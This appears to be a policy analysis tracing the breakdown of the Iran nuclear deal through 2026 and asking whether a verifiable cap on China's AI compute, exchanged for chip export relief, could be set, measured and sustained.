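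| Date | Enriched uranium | Highest level | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 110 kg | 3.67 per cent | About a year |
| February 2021 | About 2,970 kg | 20 per cent (18 kg) | About three months |
| Late 2024 | About 6,600 kg | 60 per cent (182 kg) | Two weeks or less |
| 13 June 2025 | About 9,900 kg | 60 per cent (441 kg) | Less than a week |
| November 2026 | Not verified | Not verified | Nobody can calculate it |

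The 60 per cent material accounts for most of the change. On the assumptions used earlier for breakout time, making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 4,820 SWU from natural uranium but only about 113 SWU from 38 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, because nearly 98 per cent of the work is already done. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could have done the rest in nine days, and by June 2025 Iran had enough 60 per cent uranium for 11 batches of 25 kg. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from an American advocacy group that favours pressure on Iran, estimated that Iran could have enriched the whole stock to 90 per cent in under a month.

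### How the inspectors lost track

Inspectors measure a country's uranium once, then rely on their seals and cameras and check only what has gone in or out. This unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, lets them work out what the country has today from what it had before. If the record breaks, they have to count again from the beginning. A new count shows how much material is there now, but not whether someone removed some during the gap.

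Iran interrupted the monitoring record for centrifuges first. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. For more than a year it let the cameras in its centrifuge workshops keep running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022 the IAEA's Board censured Iran over the undeclared uranium, and Iran took down 27 cameras. The agency never received the recordings. By May 2025, according to a summary of an IAEA report, Iran had removed all the equipment installed to monitor the deal. Nobody outside Iran has since known how many centrifuges it has made.

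Inspectors kept a record of Iran's enriched uranium for longer, because they could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement. That record ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped all inspections in the country for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, at Natanz and Fordow.

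Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It later readmitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but has not let them into any of the bombed ones. After five months, the IAEA already considered its check of the uranium long overdue, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In another confidential report, covered in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the agency wrote that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's "size, composition or whereabouts".

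Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, thought Iran had probably moved its 60 per cent uranium to tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for American bombs. The strikes blocked the tunnel entrances. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the agency believed a significant amount was there. JINSA's *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal* also places most of the uranium in those tunnels.

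The agency cannot confirm this from satellite pictures, however, which can show trucks and blocked tunnels but not what is in a container. The material is also easy to move, because as gas it would weigh about 650 kg without its cylinders and a few lorries could carry it all.

The gap is more worrying because inspectors have never visited one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Iran declared the plant, its fourth, at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have also never visited a deeply buried site near Natanz known as Pickaxe Mountain, where JINSA reports that construction increased between the wars of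 2025 and 2026.

Both gaps matter because a government that already has 60 per cent uranium needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. About 170 IR-6 centrifuges, roughly one cascade, could do the 113 SWU in a little over five weeks if each machine performed as outside analysts expected. Iranian officials say that enrichment stopped after the strikes, but inspectors cannot check this. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reported no evidence to the contrary, though she thought that some centrifuges had probably survived.

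### Snapback and the dispute over 18 October

The European governments had one strong measure left, the power to restore UN sanctions, which would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Russia was also due to take over the Security Council's presidency on 1 October, and JINSA expected Russia to stall. On 28 August the three governments notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

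They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September in Cairo, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and Grossi agreed on a procedure for restarting inspections, but the Europeans found it insufficient because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. After the effort failed, the Europeans said Iran had not engaged seriously, while Araghchi said he had made progress with France but Washington had refused to approve the result.

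On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, five short of the nine votes required, so it failed without a veto. The six old resolutions took effect again on 28 September. They include a demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, so Iran's formal limit went from 5,060 working centrifuges back to zero.

Iran, China and Russia argue that snapback never happened and that every remaining UN restriction ended on 18 October 2025. They say the Europeans had lost the right to complain, because they had not delivered the promised trade and had skipped steps in the dispute procedure. The EU had also kept the proliferation sanctions that it was due to lift in October 2023. The Europeans reply that they began the dispute procedure in January 2020 and kept those sanctions only because Iran was breaking the limits.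 In a joint statement with the United States, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), they call the restored resolutions a "clear, legal and operational reality".

The Europeans had a much stronger claim to trigger snapback than the United States did in 2020, because they had never left the deal. But winning the vote did not make China or Russia enforce the result. Snapback could also deter little by then, because Iran had long since stopped observing the nuclear limits. In response, Iran immediately said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. It formally ended the arrangement in November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

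### The war and the memorandum of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during new US-Iranian nuclear talks. Iran struck back at targets across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated the memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed in June.

*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the memorandum's terms. The strait would reopen, and Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides would settle what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States would end "all types of sanctions", including the primary sanctions that the JCPOA had left almost untouched, and would immediately allow Iran to sell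 oil. The parties left everything else about enrichment for a final deal within 60 days. The United States thus promised more relief than it had under the JCPOA, in exchange for nuclear limits that the parties had not yet agreed on.

The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators had already met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June and met again in Doha despite the strikes, but they spent little time on nuclear questions. Trump told The New York Times that he could accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment, but Iran wanted a shorter one. Iran also refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites before a final agreement, so the IAEA could not establish how much uranium the parties were bargaining over.

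The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal or an extension. Two days later Trump announced what he called "Economic Warfare" against Iran, with penalties for any country that traded with it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026), both governments had violated the ceasefire, though Iran did not seem to be making a concerted effort to rebuild its nuclear programme.

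On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but, according to the four Western sponsors, put off the report several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with China and Russia against. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) described new UN penalties as unlikely because either country can veto them. The same week, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

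Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting.

By late November the talks had stalled over Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. The United States wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to discuss the uranium enriched to 60 per cent but not to send it abroad. He also doubted that an American promise would last, asking in Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) what the point would be of an agreement that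 "is violated two months later".

On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement and was not looking for one "in any way, shape, or form" (Reuters, *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran*, 2026). In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi replied that Iran was still ready to talk if Washington was sincere, and was also ready for another war (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

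### What caused the collapse

The timing of Iran's breaches is the best evidence against the American withdrawal. Iran stayed within its enrichment limits for about three and a half years, including more than a year after Trump withdrew from the deal. It announced its first breach days after Washington ended the exemptions from its oil sanctions, and it asked for oil sales and banking in return for stopping. It is hard to see why Iran would have begun to breach the limits in 2019 if it had still been selling 2.5 million barrels of oil a day under the deal. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) concludes that the deal was working and that the United States abandoned it without a viable alternative.

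The withdrawal does not explain how far Iran went. A government that only wanted its oil trade back could have stopped at 4.5 per cent and left the cameras in place. The Europeans told the Board in 2024 that "Iran's choices and decisions" were the source of the crisis, and they have a strong case. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent three months after Joe Biden took office promising to return to the deal, and it had no civilian need for a growing stock. By then a killing and sabotage had provoked Iran, and it probably wanted something to trade. But it kept adding to the stock for four years, long after the first few kilograms had shown what it could do.

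Iran's rejection of the 2022 draft let this continue. If Iran had accepted, it would have had to give up nearly all its enriched uranium and readmit the inspectors, so the 441 kg would almost certainly not have existed in June 2025. But the deal might not have lasted. It would have restored the old expiry dates, including the end of the centrifuge cap in January 2026, and Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, could have withdrawn the US again. Iran's engineers would also have kept what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

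Inspectors lost track of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium because of the military strikes. They could still measure the stock until the day Israel attacked, and they have measured none of it since. The strikes did not cause the short breakout time, which was already under a week by then. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that Iran has lost its main enrichment plants, which the JCPOA would have left running, and the bombing did do more than the deal to limit Iran's centrifuges. But it also left Iran's government with enough material for several bombs, more reason to want them and no inspectors watching the tunnels.

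Those who think the deal only postponed a crisis can accept all of this, because their complaint is that the limits were temporary. The dispute over undeclared uranium would have arisen without the withdrawal, because Israel had already taken the archive that led inspectors to Turquzabad when the United States withdrew. Snapback would have expired in October 2025 even if every party had complied with the deal.

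As a rough comparison, if everyone had kept to the deal's schedule, in December 2026 Iran would be replacing its old centrifuges with better ones, but it would still have no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, and inspectors would be at Natanz every day. The most critical estimate put breakout time in those years at four months, whereas it was actually two weeks or less by late 2024. The crisis that critics expected would have come closer to January 2031, when the limits on the stockpile and enrichment level ended. Perhaps Iran would have refused to extend them, leaving the powers with much the same choice between accepting its programme and bombing it. They would, however, have had about five more years to prepare and would have known where the uranium was.

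## Whether a Chinese compute cap could be set and checked in the same way

Inspectors could tell whether Iran was complying because the deal capped things they could count and weigh. A cap on China's compute would also need to limit something measurable, and that quantity would have to track the danger closely enough for a breach to matter. Nearly all the research on such caps is about rules for both the United States and China, but the measurement problem is much the same if the cap applies only to China.

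### What to cap

The three obvious candidates each have a rough counterpart in the Iranian deal. The pairings are inferred by analogy, not taken from the AI literature.

| Quantity under the cap | Nuclear counterpart | What inspectors would have to see | What loosens the cap over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips held | Centrifuges installed | Where the chips are and how many | Faster chips and better algorithms |
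| Total computing power, in operations per second | Enrichment capacity, in SWU a year | The same, plus the speed of each type of chip | Better algorithms |
| Size of the largest training run, in FLOP | Enrichment level | What the chips are doing | Better algorithms, and more computing after training |

The last pairing is the least exact. An inspector can measure the enrichment level of a uranium sample years after the centrifuges have stopped, but no comparable test shows how many operations it took to train a finished AI model. Someone has to observe the training or reconstruct the count from records.

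Counting chips is the least intrusive option, but it shows little about how a developer uses them. A limit on training runs addresses the worry about powerful models most directly, but checking it requires the most access.

Researchers have mostly preferred the limit on training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, so they deliberately set low thresholds.

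### A worked example with the chips licensed in 2026

The size of a training run is a simple product:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

In 2026 Washington cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. That makes 750,000 chips. NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in training, but a footnote adds "With sparsity". This means that the figure applies to calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. Ordinary training gets about half of it, or 989.5 trillion. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90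 days (7,776,000 seconds), the chips could do:

750,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP

One company with its own 75,000 chips could do a tenth of that, or 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP.

Anyone who missed the footnote would get a result twice as large. So would a developer who trained in an 8-bit format, in which the chip runs twice as fast. A treaty would therefore have to specify the number format and how to treat sparsity, much as the parties to the Iran deal had to decide which uranium counted towards the 300 kg limit.

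A Chinese compute cap would also have to define which chips count. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, out of 3.4 million requested. The approved total includes both Nvidia and AMD chips. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, twice the reported ceiling for one company.

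Far fewer chips arrived than the licences allow. Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had each received 10,000 H200s by August. A month later, Stan wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. The 20,000 delivered could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a small fraction of what the licences would allow. The licences limit only what American companies may sell, so none of these numbers is a ceiling on China's compute.

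### A breakout time for AI

The Iran negotiators started with the year of warning they wanted and worked back to a limit on centrifuges. A chip limit can be worked out the same way. Suppose governments most feared a training run of 10^27 FLOP. All 750,000 licensed chips could finish it in 39 days if engineers could link them across ten companies' data centres, which would be very hard. To make the run take a year at the same utilisation, a treaty would have to limit China to about 80,000 H200s or their equivalent.

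Capping the number of chips is attractive because it also limits the speed of training, and inspectors would not need to know what any chip was computing. With only 80,000 chips in the country, nobody could finish the run in much less than a year.

The difficulty is choosing where to set the cap. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is based on how much material a bomb needs, but the figure of 10^27 has no similar basis. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is one reason they chose such a low threshold.

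Commercial demand also makes a compute cap harder to set. Chinese companies need chips to run AI services for their customers as well as to train models, so a cap high enough for business use would probably leave plenty of compute for a very large training run. The same problem arose with Iran, because enough enrichment capacity to fuel a power reactor is also enough to make material for a bomb.

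Breakout would also be harder to reverse than it would have been for Iran. Iran would have needed as much uranium for a second bomb as for the first, but a developer can copy a finished model almost for free. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

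### Why a compute cap loosens by itself

On the assumptions used earlier, making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 4,820 SWU, the same as in 2015. Iran's newer centrifuges did that work faster, but no discovery could reduce the amount of work. In AI, chips get faster, and researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing.

Scher and colleagues say that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute rises rapidly, and that models trained at their threshold by the time an agreement took effect could be much more capable than those trained at it today. The exact rate is uncertain. Assume, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year:

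| Years after signing | Compute for what takes 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP today | H200s needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 750,000 |
| 5 | 7.2 × 10^25 | About 23,000 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10^24 | About 730 |
| 15 | 7.0 × 10^22 | About 23 |

The cap of 80,000 chips would have to fall to 2,500 after five years to preserve the year of warning. A fixed cap would give less and less warning from the first day, at a pace nobody had agreed to, whereas the Iranian limits expired on dates the parties had chosen.

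Daley describes reasoning models as another source of drift, because they do extra computing when they answer a question and can gain new capabilities without a new training run. He still thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large run needs many chips, a lot of power and much coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he treats training compute as a warning sign, which the parties would have to replace with another as the technology changed.

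One remedy is to lower the threshold regularly, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests as an ideal. China would then be asked to accept a tighter limit every year or two, and each reduction would be a chance to reopen the deal. Scher and colleagues would let the parties revise their thresholds but would also restrict research into better algorithms, so that the old thresholds stayed effective for longer.

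The restriction on research would be logical but very hard to police. Its closest equivalent in the Iran deal, the ban on weapons-design work, was also the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. An algorithm can be a few pages of text, and developing one doesn't require uranium, as secret weapons work eventually would.

### How AI researchers read the Iran deal

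Baker looked for new monitoring methods in the JCPOA and found only one, the procurement channel. The rest was mostly standard IAEA practice, which inspectors carried out more often or at more kinds of sites. This makes the deal a less encouraging precedent for AI, because its negotiators could draw on methods the agency had tested for decades.

Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because those methods were also limited at first. The IAEA initially inspected only research reactors, and during the 1960s it extended its inspections to all of a country's declared plants. It began looking seriously for undeclared plants only after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baker concludes that governments should begin with an incomplete system for AI and give it flexible powers, so that they can strengthen it quickly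 after a scare.

He also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure, though the Turquzabad warehouse makes that record look worse than it did in 2023.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) instead draws a political lesson from the American withdrawal, that the willingness of key states to follow through can be critical. This is compatible with Baker's reading, since good inspection could not keep the United States in the deal.

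### What could check a cap today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem as nuclear inspectors do. Verifiers must confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the operator says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Drawing on interviews with 18 experts, the paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

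| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected logs of their activity for confidential analysis | Basic features exist, but the system needs research, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
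| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing a site has done | Needs development, including secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Ready to set up, though effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Questioners look for inconsistencies | Ready to set up, though some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

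The sensor layer most resembles uranium accounting. The operator declares every job its chips have run. Verifiers repeat parts of those jobs on a secure computer to check the declarations. They then add up the computing all the jobs required and compare it with the total implied by the power meters. A gap would suggest an undeclared job, just as missing kilograms would suggest that someone had diverted uranium.

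Nobody has yet shown that these checks work against a determined government. An operator could write code designed to pass the repeat test, or explain a gap by claiming that its chips ran inefficiently. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The chips are slightly further along than the rest of the system. NVIDIA's specification for the H200 already includes Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip processes it, but the feature is designed for customers' security and does not produce a record that a foreign inspector could trust.

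Wasil, Reed and colleagues list cruder methods that a government could use without the other side's consent, such as satellite images, customs records and estimates of electricity use. These methods suit a cap on large data centres. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 75,000 of them at full power need more than 50 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites or grid operators. The researchers also describe ways to evade each method. An operator could put a data centre underground, send its heat into a lake, place it beside a power station or divide the chips among many small sites.

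Whether these checks are enough depends on the size of the threshold. In 90 days, about 325 H200s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and three or four could reach the level at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but their limit also covers much smaller clusters. A cluster of 325 chips needs about 230 kilowatts, which would not stand out on any grid. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for thousands of chips running for months, but even 1,000 H200s would reach about three times the 10^24 limit in 90 days.

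Scher and colleagues' proposal therefore requires tracking almost every chip. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, tips and inspections. Owners would move these chips into monitored buildings, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. This is close to what the IAEA did with Iran's rotor tubes, but Iran had thousands of centrifuges at a handful of sites, whereas there are millions of chips, owned by many companies.

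### What inspection would reveal

China would have to weigh what else inspectors might learn while checking its compliance. Daley imagines a milder agreement than a cap, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance. Even to confirm that a run had stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how the operator connects them, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could show how fast China could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how its best laboratories train their models.

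He says a treaty needs "filterability", meaning that inspectors receive proof of compliance and the inspected side can check that they receive nothing else. He calls it "conjecture" that anyone can achieve this against a foreign government. He also expects better monitoring technology to make the problem worse in some ways. Software that can find a forbidden run in power and network data could also infer a laboratory's schedule from it, so the inspected country would offer less data, and the other side would respond to the uncertainty by demanding more access.

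But Baker cites precedents in which countries accepted some scrutiny of sensitive weapons and facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Under New START, a later treaty, crews opened the front of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Iran also accepted cameras near its centrifuges.

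These precedents are good evidence that China might agree to disclose the locations and numbers of its chips, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a limit on training runs. Inspectors who need only the number of warheads can count them under covers that hide everything else, whereas inspectors of a training run would have to check the secret work itself. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has no obvious parallel to verifying what software or hardware is doing. As far as disclosure is concerned, China would therefore find a cap on chips or total computing power easier to accept than a limit on training runs.

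### Where China would be harder than Iran

A Chinese compute cap would need to cover chips made in China as well as American ones, just as a limit on Iran's centrifuges needed to cover those made in Iran as well as imports. Chinese chips already dominate the home market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Baker counts the concentration of the world's chip supply chain as an advantage over uranium, but it helps outsiders less when the factories are in the country under the cap. Wasil, Reed and colleagues list local manufacturing as a way to evade customs checks. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chip factories, much as they had access to Iran's rotor workshops.

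A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, which Iran could not do with centrifuges. James reports that most of each company's licensed H200s must stay outside mainland China. A cap on chips in Chinese territory would miss these, so a treaty would have to count compute by who uses it. The United States has started to collect information on users without Chinese consent. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote use. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences. The rule depends on data centres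 reporting honestly, and a front company can hide the real customer.

A chip cap would begin with a less certain inventory than Iran's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that some of Nvidia's licence requests involved possible fronts for chip smuggling, so even American records may be wrong about where chips went. Baker also finds no AI equivalent of environmental sampling, one of inspectors' best tools, which worked even at the Kalaye workshop after it had been cleaned up. If someone moves chips out of a building, inspectors may find no trace of them. However, if manufacturers keep making faster chips, a secret stock from 2026 will be a shrinking share of total computing power, whereas enriched uranium stays as useful as ever. Better algorithms would offset some of this decline by making the old chips more useful.

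The committee notes that the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, though both are best known for consumer services. The same cluster of chips could serve both military and civilian customers, and China could refuse a visit on security grounds. The JCPOA's 24-day access procedure would be too slow, because in that time a company with 75,000 H200s could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the largest runs of 2024, and then delete the records. Daley wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

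By 2015 the IAEA had been inspecting Iran under the same safeguards agreement for four decades, but no organisation has ever inspected a data centre for an arms control treaty. Scher and colleagues would create a technical body under a council led by the United States and China, and Daley suggests a jointly run secretariat. Either would need trained staff, tested equipment and some trust from both governments before its findings were taken seriously. Daley proposes that agencies, laboratories and chip makers start testing methods together before there is a treaty. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed the methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, and if the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall about a millionfold in that time.

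## What chip relief could buy, and whether limits on China alone would last

A trade of easier American export controls for a cap on China's compute alone depends on four premises:

1. Beijing wants American chips enough to accept a limit in return.
2. Washington can release the relief gradually and take it back if China cheats.
3. Washington can promise relief that lasts.
4. China's leaders can defend at home a limit that the United States does not share.

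Several published proposals come close to this trade. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China in May 2026 that loosening the controls as a "sweetener" would be worth considering, but in return he wants an agreement that restricts powerful models in both countries. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes regulating sales so that America's total compute stays ahead, which Washington could do without any Chinese promise. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the AI talks. All three differ from the Iran deal, so the comparison below is mostly inference.

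### What Beijing asked for and what it refused

In August 2025 Beijing asked Washington to relax its chip controls as part of a trade deal, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Beijing complained that the controls kept Chinese companies from making their own AI chips. RANE (2025) reported that Beijing was pressing for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. An insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", which design and manufacture China's leading AI chips.

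Washington offered finished chips instead. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which FDD (2025) describes as nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had been allowed to export there. He asked for a quarter of the revenue but did not ask China to limit its computing. In January, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the H200, according to the newsletter AI Central. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that "very few" had arrived. By November, several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

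Iran took its sanctions relief as fast as it could, and its crude exports rose by half in the first full year. China turned down most of the chips Washington offered, even though the offer did not require it to cap its computing. A government that refuses chips it could simply buy is unlikely to accept a cap to get the same chips.

Beijing may be less indifferent to the chips than its refusal suggests. Chinese companies want them. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan said that limited access to compute constrained Chinese AI laboratories, and attributed this to export controls and a shortage of capital. The two governments also set conflicting conditions. AI Central reports that Washington required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. Chinese companies also had an alternative to buying chips. In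 the CFR podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. A November 2026 rule closed much of that route, so refusing chips may hurt Beijing more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

Beijing's conduct is consistent if its first aim is to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* observed after the H20 decision of 2025 that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the "paucity of orders" for the H200 similarly, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The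 relief Beijing would make concessions for is therefore probably memory and chipmaking tools, or chips well beyond the H200.

### How China's leverage compares with Iran's

Iran's main threat was to enrich more uranium. Until it closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it could do little to the American economy. China can do much more damage, and has shown it will respond to chip controls in particular. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how Beijing added several rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, to its export control list after the American tariffs of April 2025. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chip, China stopped all rare earth exports, to every country.

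This leverage has affected how Washington enforces its rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reported that in November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China is also a large enough market for American companies to lobby for access, whereas they had much less at stake in Iran. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months pressing for the H200 decision.

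China is in a weak position on chips. McGuire estimated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. CNAS (2026) calculated that the H200s allowed under the American policy of January 2026 would provide roughly twice the computing power of all the chips Chinese factories were due to make that year. Iran's position was almost the reverse, since it could build all the centrifuges it needed but lacked customers for its oil.

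Analysts disagree about whether China's shortage will get worse. McGuire expects it to, because frontier models need more computing power each year, and he thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough to train one in a reasonable time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. The evidence so far is mixed. Mallaby put Chinese laboratories only three to six months behind, which supports Chatham House's view, but they also complain constantly about compute, as McGuire would expect.

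The answer affects whether either side wants a deal now. If McGuire is right, Washington's position improves each year, so it has little reason to offer relief now. If Chatham House is right, Beijing can wait until it no longer needs relief. In 2013 Washington and Tehran both had reason to fear delay, because Iran's centrifuges were multiplying while its oil income fell. It is hard to see why Washington and Beijing would both fear delay over chips, unless each is unsure enough of its own forecast to want a deal as insurance.

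### Paying for a cap with the thing it caps

Iran accepted a limit on centrifuges in return for money and trade. If the United States gave China chips in return for a limit on compute, those chips would count towards the limit, as if the six powers had given Iran centrifuges.

A tighter cap leaves less room to offer chips as relief, and one low enough to give a year's warning would leave almost none to sell. The cap worked out earlier, 80,000 H200s or their equivalent, would make a training run of 10^27 FLOP last a year. If China already held home-made chips worth half of that, it could import at most 40,000 H200s, about a twentieth of the 750,000 that Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy. The chips waiting in Hong Kong would amount to more than seven times the whole cap.

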